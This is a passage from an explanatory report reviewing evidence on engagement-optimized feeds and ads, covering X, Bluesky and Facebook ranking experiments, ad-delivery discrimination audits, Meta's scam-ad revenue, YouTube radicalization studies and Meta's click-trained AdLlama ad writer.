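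Replies, which Twitter's 2023 formula weighted 27 times as heavily as likes, may be part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in autumn 2024 by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed reflected their values, but posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values, and the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them.

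The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". According to Bier, X then gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X removed much of the problem while still ranking by engagement, but nobody outside the company has published a test of this.

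X's feed also includes filters and other adjustments, so comparing it with a chronological feed doesn't isolate the effect of the engagement objective. A team led by William Brady came closer to isolating it by building its own engagement ranker for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. The team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, 2026).

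In the experiment reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party, and they enjoyed Bluesky less than people with the redesigned feed did. They didn't interact more with toxic posts, which hardly anyone in the study interacted with. A small group of very active users produces most of the engagement with such posts, and a ranker that learns from it shows everyone else the resulting feed. According to a summary of the paper, the researchers detected no change over the eight weeks in how extreme participants' own views on issues were.

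### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third timeline from users' ratings. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the pool of about twenty. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement timeline, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

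Nearly all of this reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat's timeline, for example, would contain fewer posts in which Republicans insult Democrats, but about as many in which Democrats insult Republicans. It would also contain fewer Republican posts overall. The simulated timeline had no statistically significant advantage over the engagement timeline in how readers felt about the other side afterward.

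Stated preference is therefore another proxy, and like YouTube's satisfaction measures, it leaves out the effect on people other than the reader. Milli and colleagues made a small change to the simulation, breaking ties between tweets with the same score by choosing those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, while a platform could look for civil posts from the other side among millions.

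Other researchers have asked users to choose in advance what a feed should favour. In two experiments, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own X feeds by values they had picked as important. In a blind comparison, participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the usual engagement-ranked one, though this became harder as they combined more values. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found alternatives based on stated preferences more satisfying, and blamed the gap between stated and revealed preferences on platforms' incentives. Neither result shows that people would keep using such a feed for months.

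### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiment on ranking and political attitudes. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers randomly moved some of these users to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

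People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) adds in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one). Related Facebook experiments that removed reshared posts or cut content from like-minded sources by a third also had no measurable effect on polarization.

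Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project independently, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence. A separate limitation was that every participant already used the platforms, so the experiment could measure only what happened when someone stopped using the ranked feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without X's involvement. In summer 2023, they paid American X users to stick to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

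Among these 1,206 people, those who switched to the algorithm used X more than those who didn't. They also moved to the right on several current issues:

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

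An index of all the questions about policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected. Party identification, affective polarization and well-being did not change.

Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes among the 3,759 people who started on it. The estimated effect on the index was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and it was precise enough to make a liberal shift of 0.12 very unlikely. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

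Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow are a large part of the explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Some users then followed conservative activists they found this way, and would keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. At the end, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. Those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their feeds than those who hadn't.

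However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds. People who prefer a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one, and adjusting for age, education and similar traits can't fully rule this out. The experiment also doesn't show that ranking for engagement always favours conservatives. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributed the shift to the amplification of engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the platform owner's preferences as a possible influence, which their experiment can't separate from the effect of amplifying engaging posts.

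### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied exposure to only one kind of content. Their experiment, which appeared in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that sent each X feed to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

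The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of changed feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term growth in American polarization, but that growth is slow, so the comparison makes a two-degree change sound larger than it is.

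Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one group and rose by only 23% in the other. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the first change should have had about four times the effect of the second. The effects were nearly equal, but each has a margin of error of about two degrees, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the effect depends on the amount of hostile content. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

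Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' ranking. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked toxic posts lower. Two replaced or supplemented political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties or were likely to interest both sides. The last added news from credible sources.

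Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Only two alternatives had a significant effect on their own, one that added news and one that moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Three of the ten main outcomes they had specified in advance changed significantly, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all three. But the effect on polarization is tiny and only just passes the usual statistical test.

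These experiments also give a rough idea of what a platform would lose by showing less hostility. In Stray and colleagues' test, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Even so, the loss looks much smaller than what Meta would lose by returning to chronological order. A company may still refuse to accept such a loss, as Facebook did in 2020 when it weakened the demotion of "bad for the world" posts to avoid losing visits.

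### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | No change | No change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No change | More conservative on current issues |
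| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap narrower by about 1.5 degrees | No change in support for partisan violence |

The 2020 results from Meta and the 2023 results from X are consistent if switching an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo its effects. On X, switching it off didn't undo them. Meta's experiment had no group that switched the algorithm on, so its null result is equally compatible with Facebook's ranking having shaped people's views years earlier, through the pages and groups they joined, and with the ranking never having had such an effect. No published experiment on Facebook distinguishes between these explanations.

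The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because switching to it removed both engagement ranking and Meta's measures to limit that ranking's side effects. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that people saw more untrustworthy content without the algorithm because Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Removing both could leave attitudes unchanged even if each had an effect. The same problem would arise in any comparison with a platform that polices its own feed.

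Platforms also differ in how much politics they show. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of the posts in either X feed were political. On Facebook in late 2020, posts that linked to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw, according to Iyer. The Facebook figure is based on a narrower definition of political content, but the difference is still very large. Re-ranking a feed of mostly family photographs and hobby groups can't change a user's exposure to politics as much as re-ranking one that is half political.

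Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, and such reactions can fade within hours. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in answers to questions about that summer's news but no change in feelings about the parties, which people form over many years. Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings on X, but by removing nine-tenths of the most hostile posts, which neither of X's own feeds does.

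The length of the experiments explains less about their results than one might expect. If the effect of a week without hostile posts kept accumulating, several months of milder re-ranking should have produced a change of far more than 1.5 degrees. More likely, people's feelings adjust quickly to what they are seeing and then stop changing. But none of the experiments followed users for years, and like Facebook's 2018 holdout test, they can't detect any change in what authors write when a platform changes everyone's ranking.

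The strongest evidence that optimizing for engagement caused identifiable harm concerns what feeds show people. Engagement ranking on Twitter promoted anger and hostility that readers said they didn't want, and a ranker that researchers built for Bluesky had a similar effect. The evidence that this changes what people believe is much weaker. It is mainly modest shifts on one unusually political platform and small changes in feeling when researchers altered how much hostility people saw.

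### Leaving the platform altogether

Much of the public debate is about the effect of using social media at all, which none of these experiments measures. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news and became less polarized on political issues, though their feelings about the parties didn't change significantly. After the experiment, they still used Facebook less than the control group. The study included only people willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100 or less, so it provides little evidence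 about the most attached users.

A larger experiment in 2020 included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation can have political effects where switching to a chronological feed doesn't, because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they followed under the algorithm's influence.

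The deactivation results don't set an upper limit on the harm from ranking, even though ranking is only one part of Facebook. Contact with friends may make people happier while the ranking makes them less happy. Deactivation removes both, so the ranking could do more harm than Facebook does overall. The direct tests give little sign of this, however. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that a different feed changed well-being, at least for the average adult.

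People may also use a platform more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this in *Digital Addiction* on about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group $2.50 for every hour it cut from its social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit. They let another group set its own daily limits, which people with perfect self-control would not need, and did not pay it to use less. This group used social media 22 minutes less a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

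From these responses, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which fits the model of an impulsive and a reflective self. The estimate depends on their own economic model, and their definition of social media included web browsers and YouTube. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from ranking, because people can lose track of time in a chronological feed or a group chat too.

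In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found a different reason why people might use something that makes them worse off. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks while other students kept using it. Students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, but they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many students apparently used the apps mainly because being the only one not on them would be worse.

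In the two-selves model, return visits are a better guide to value than session length, but they can't reveal whether users would prefer that an app didn't exist. A student in Bursztyn and colleagues' study could think carefully each day before opening an app and still have that preference. The students may have found it hard to imagine a campus where everyone had left the app, and other age groups may feel differently. The result also concerns the whole app rather than its ranking alone, and a chronological TikTok might trap people in the same way as long as their friends were on it.

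## Audits and investigations of ad delivery and recommendations in use

The feed experiments depended on volunteers and mostly measured average changes in attitude or mood. They could not have detected a system that shows job ads mainly to men, or one that sends fraudulent ads to the people most likely to believe them. Researchers and journalists look for such patterns by examining live systems from outside, usually without the company's help.

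### Ways to study a system from outside

In the most controlled method, a researcher buys two ads that differ in one respect, aims them at the same people at the same time, and reads the platform's report on who saw each. If the audiences differ, the cause must be that one difference or chance. But the result applies only to the ads the researcher bought, and the researcher relies on the platform's counts.

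Scripted accounts are programs that pose as users and follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the first recommended video. They can record thousands of recommendations cheaply, but they only measure how the system responds to users who behave like the script, which few people do.

Donated browsing data come from volunteers who let software record what they see or click, as in Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter timelines. These data describe real behaviour, but recommendations and users' choices continually influence each other, so it is hard to tell whether a pattern began with the users or the recommender.

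Leaked files can contain figures that no outsider could measure, such as a company's own estimate of how much fraud it carries. But someone chose which files to leak, just as someone chose the exhibits in the New Mexico trial.

### Who sees a job ad

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, some of them for eleven kinds of job, including lawyer and lumberjack. They ran all the job ads at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and chose clicks as the objective. Even so, in the most extreme cases the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51% for cheap houses to 73% for luxury rentals.

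Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, then estimated the racial makeup of each ad's audience from Facebook's report of where the ad appeared. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, so local tastes can't explain the result. They didn't do this for the job ads, which makes the racial figures for those ads less reliable than the gender figures.

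The skew began before users had a chance to react. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, the audiences also swapped within an hour, although men and women clicked on the ads about as often as before. In another test, they made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Ads whose hidden pictures were of stereotypically male interest still went to an audience that was about 60% male, compared with 45% for the others. Software must have analyzed the image files and estimated who would be interested.

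An estimate of this kind can have a large effect because only the ad that wins an auction is shown. Suppose a lumber company bids $1 per click, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving aside ad quality, which Facebook also scores, showing the ad is worth $0.02 for a man and $0.01 for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth $0.015 for everyone, the lumber ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so a two-to-one difference in predicted interest produces an entirely male audience. This can happen without anyone programming the software to favor men, and even without data on gender if the software has other data that correlate with it.

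Ad prices alone can skew who sees an ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. The ad ran in about 190 countries, and men saw it 20% more often than women, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. Lower interest among women doesn't explain the gap, because women were more likely to click on the ad, as Ali and colleagues note. Other advertisers pay a premium to reach younger women, so software that looks for the cheapest views buys fewer views from them.

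Ali and colleagues confirmed this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male with very low budgets and under 45% male with high ones, presumably because the bigger budgets could pay for the more expensive auctions.

This second kind of skew doesn't depend on a world-directed objective. An advertiser who asks only for as many views as possible is buying something close to a deliverable, and ad delivery will still favour people who are cheap to reach. The test with transparent pictures also used Facebook's "reach" setting, which aims for views, so Facebook apparently considers relevance whatever the advertiser requests. Optimizing for clicks probably makes the skew in job ads worse, but switching to a deliverable wouldn't remove it.

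Ali and colleagues caution that although their lumber ads went mostly to white men, other companies' lumber ads may not. They also distinguish skewed delivery from discrimination. An uneven audience for cosmetics ads has few legal consequences, whereas American law forbids discrimination in advertising homes, jobs and credit.

### A court settlement that set a target

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over its delivery of housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Meta later chose to apply the system to job and credit ads too.

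Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each ad, Meta takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and calculates what share of all their recent ad impressions went to each group, such as women. It compares this with the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible impressions, but the ad's own impressions are 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is

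½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1.

When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of ads and by race for 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

A company can meet this target without helping anyone. Suppose women account for 6,000 of an ad's impressions and men for 4,000, when the eligible shares are equal. Cutting the women's impressions to 4,000 brings the variance to zero, but no additional man sees the ad. Showing the ad another 2,000 times to men who have already seen it has the same effect. Because the target counts ads rather than viewers, Meta could also correct delivery only for small advertisers and leave it unchanged for its largest ones. Imana and colleagues found these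 loopholes in the terms of the settlement but did not show that Meta used all of them.

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system on real ads by running the same ad with and without it. The system reduced the variance, as the settlement required, but the corrected ads reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Advertisers can't see this happening because Meta sets the bids and doesn't report the adjustments. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for fairness.

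The official reviewer could not have discovered this, because it recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, buys no test ads and receives no information about costs. The reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved. The settlement provided for these reviews until at least June 2026, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*.

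Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, but Ali and colleagues suggested that it might not cover a platform that chooses the audience itself. In 2023, a California appeals court accepted this kind of argument in Liapes v. Facebook, a private lawsuit by a woman who said that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. In 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., let a civil rights group pursue a similar claim about ads for for-profit colleges. Both decisions only allowed the cases to proceed, so neither court has found that Meta's delivery software discriminated.

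### Scam ads at Meta

Reuters' reporting on scam ads at Meta relies mainly on leaked files. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, the first of which appeared in November 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That works out to about $1.30 per thousand ads.

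Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that the true number was lower, but he wouldn't say what it was. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system picks ads to match a user's interests. Even without any special setting, when someone clicks on a promise of easy money, the system predicts a higher chance that they will click on the next one, and the prediction is probably right. If the scammer asks Meta to optimize for sales and reports each victim's payment as a sale, the software will look for more people like the victims. The objective doesn't account for whether the buyer received anything. The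 articles don't say how many more scam ads these users see.

However, most of the Reuters report concerns managers' decisions about enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspected scammers below that threshold more to win an auction, which reduced the number of scam ads but earned Meta more from each one that ran. Stone said tests of the higher charges had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

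In a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million over six months. Revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake also counted toward this limit. If scams and banned goods brought in 10% of revenue, the team could remove at most about 1.5% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. In 2020, Facebook had similarly limited how far it demoted "bad for the world" posts to avoid losing visits.

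Taiwan tried a different approach by requiring platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Its government says investment scam ads fell by 96%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to people in other countries. Meta staff wrote that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would move too. This shift did not require anyone at Meta to plan it, because an ad budget that can't be spent in one market buys more ads in the others.

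The leaked files also show a weakness of audits. Japanese regulators were judging Meta by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Meta staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. As Stone pointed out, this also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram. But the deletions improved the results regulators saw much more than they improved the platforms as a whole, and Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for use elsewhere.

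Jeff Horwitz of Reuters checked part of the story by buying ads that asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. Agencies that resold access to Meta's protected accounts agreed to run the ads even after Horwitz told them they would break the rules. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's software also offered to write new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and to move the budget towards whichever version performed best, but Horwitz declined. This was one small campaign, but it shows that Meta still hadn't fixed the problem described in the files.

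#### Lawsuits and a European finding in 2026

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that it knowingly profits from billions of scam ads (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a suit. It alleges that Meta helped create and refine the ads and used its data on account holders to help advertisers find vulnerable people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

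The allegation that Meta helped to make the ads matters because Section 230 protects a platform only for other people's material. In June, a federal judge in Baltimore dismissed a case about fraudulent property ads, holding that Section 230 protected Meta (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In August, Meta made the same argument against a lawsuit over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on other grounds, holding that federal securities law barred the state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*).

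European law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so regulators don't have to show that Meta wrote any of the ads. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed on both counts. It said that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the European Union, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Among other things, the Commission wants Meta to find out who its advertisers are. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is more than a year's revenue from the "higher risk" scam ads.

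### Websites made for advertising

Some websites exploit advertisers instead of users. A made-for-advertising site buys visitors through sensational links, spreads a thin article across a long slideshow and fills the pages with ads. The 2023 *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, examined $123 million of spending by 21 companies. It found that made-for-advertising sites had received 15% of the money and 21% of the impressions.

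Few of these companies would have chosen such sites deliberately. Their software bought the space because it was cheap and scored well on measures such as viewability. A display ad counts as viewable, by the usual industry standard, if at least half of it is on the screen for one second. Suppose a newspaper charges $10 per thousand impressions, of which 60% are viewable, and a made-for-advertising site charges $2, with 80% viewable. A thousand viewable impressions cost $16.67 at the newspaper and $2.50 at the made-for-advertising site, so software that compares only these numbers will choose the latter.

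Viewability measures whether the seller delivered the ad, not what the viewer did next, so this case should not count as a failure of world-directed objectives. Advertisers who measured the sales their ads caused would probably have noticed that these sites produced very few. A target that someone can check without looking at later effects can therefore also go badly wrong, at least when software does the checking billions of times and no person looks at the page.

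The problem was also fairly easy to reduce. After the 2023 study, many buyers and ad exchanges began to exclude the sites, and the sites' average share of spending had fallen to 6.2% in the association's December 2024 benchmark. The benchmark covered only companies that had volunteered, so other advertisers may have improved less.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century. YouTube's automatic suggestions had led from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist material, and from videos about vegetarianism to videos about veganism. Tufekci's explanation was that a system built to keep people watching had learned to suggest videos more extreme than the ones they started with, because people are drawn to them.

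Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave this idea some statistical support in 2020. They collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and found that many people who at first commented only on milder right-wing channels later commented on white nationalist ones. But the comments don't show how people found the videos. They may have followed a recommendation or a friend's link, or searched for the channel by name.

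In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to study whether recommendations lead people to far-right videos. The videos had a small, devoted audience, whose members also tended to read far-right material elsewhere on the web. They often reached the videos through searches and outside links. If recommendations were leading them to more extreme videos, their viewing would be expected to become more extreme during a session, but it didn't. The records included the pages people visited but not the recommendations they ignored.

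A 2023 study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 American participants watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them. About 6% watched a video from a channel the researchers classed as extremist, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Most of the viewers had expressed strong resentment about race or gender in earlier surveys, and they usually subscribed to these channels or arrived from other websites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who were watching something else.

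Audits with scripted accounts have produced more mixed results. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts on videos with different political leanings. YouTube's recommendations matched an account's politics, and those for right-leaning accounts became more partisan the further the accounts followed them. Videos from channels the researchers considered problematic also became more common, but they never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations.

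Hosseinmardi and colleagues later tested YouTube's recommender with programs that first watched the same videos as a real user. One program then continued with that user's actual choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule. On average, the programs that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real user, and the difference was largest for users who had watched the most partisan material. These users were evidently choosing more extreme videos than the recommender would have given them.

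The studies disagree less than they seem to. A ranker that predicts viewing from past viewing should give partisans more of what they already watch, as happened with Haroon's accounts, but there is no particular reason for it to move a moderate viewer towards the extremes. A program that follows every suggestion also goes further along the chain of recommended videos than nearly any human would.

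The evidence in YouTube's defense has a serious gap, because Chen and Nyhan's data come from 2020 and don't show how the recommender behaved before YouTube changed it in 2019 to promote less "borderline" material. At the end of 2019 the company said Americans were spending 70% less time on such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to, so the 2020 data are compatible with a real problem that YouTube had largely fixed by then. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are better evidence about the earlier period. They also suggest that recommendations played a fairly small role, though an average over 300,000 people could hide a few hundred whom the recommender did steer toward borderline videos.

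## Language models trained or paid by clicks, approval and resolved cases

YouTube's recommender can only steer people towards videos that people have already uploaded. A language model writes its own material, so a company that rewards it for clicks or approval influences what gets written as well as who sees it. Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have trained models on signals like these, and researchers have used simulated users to study the likely results.

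### Ad text written for clicks

The model most similar to the ad-bidding systems is AdLlama, which Meta trained to write ad text that people click on. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An advertiser enters text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favours whichever performs best.

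The first model behind this feature, released in November 2023, learned by imitating rewritten ads that another language model had produced from instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". This was an output-directed objective, since nothing that happened after an ad was published affected the training. A second version added examples written by people, and AdLlama started from that version.

To build AdLlama's reward, Meta used records of advertisers who had tested several texts with the same picture, title and targeting. For each pair of texts, the engineers marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) as preferred. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of text A beating text B is

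P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of 0.4 points, for example, means a 60% chance of winning. The engineers also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring text more likely. If x is the advertiser's text and y is the model's version, training maximizes the average of

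r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y).

KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads.

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama in a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024. For comparison, half of the advertisers got the second imitation model instead. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand impressions. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%.

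Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of variations rather than their quality.

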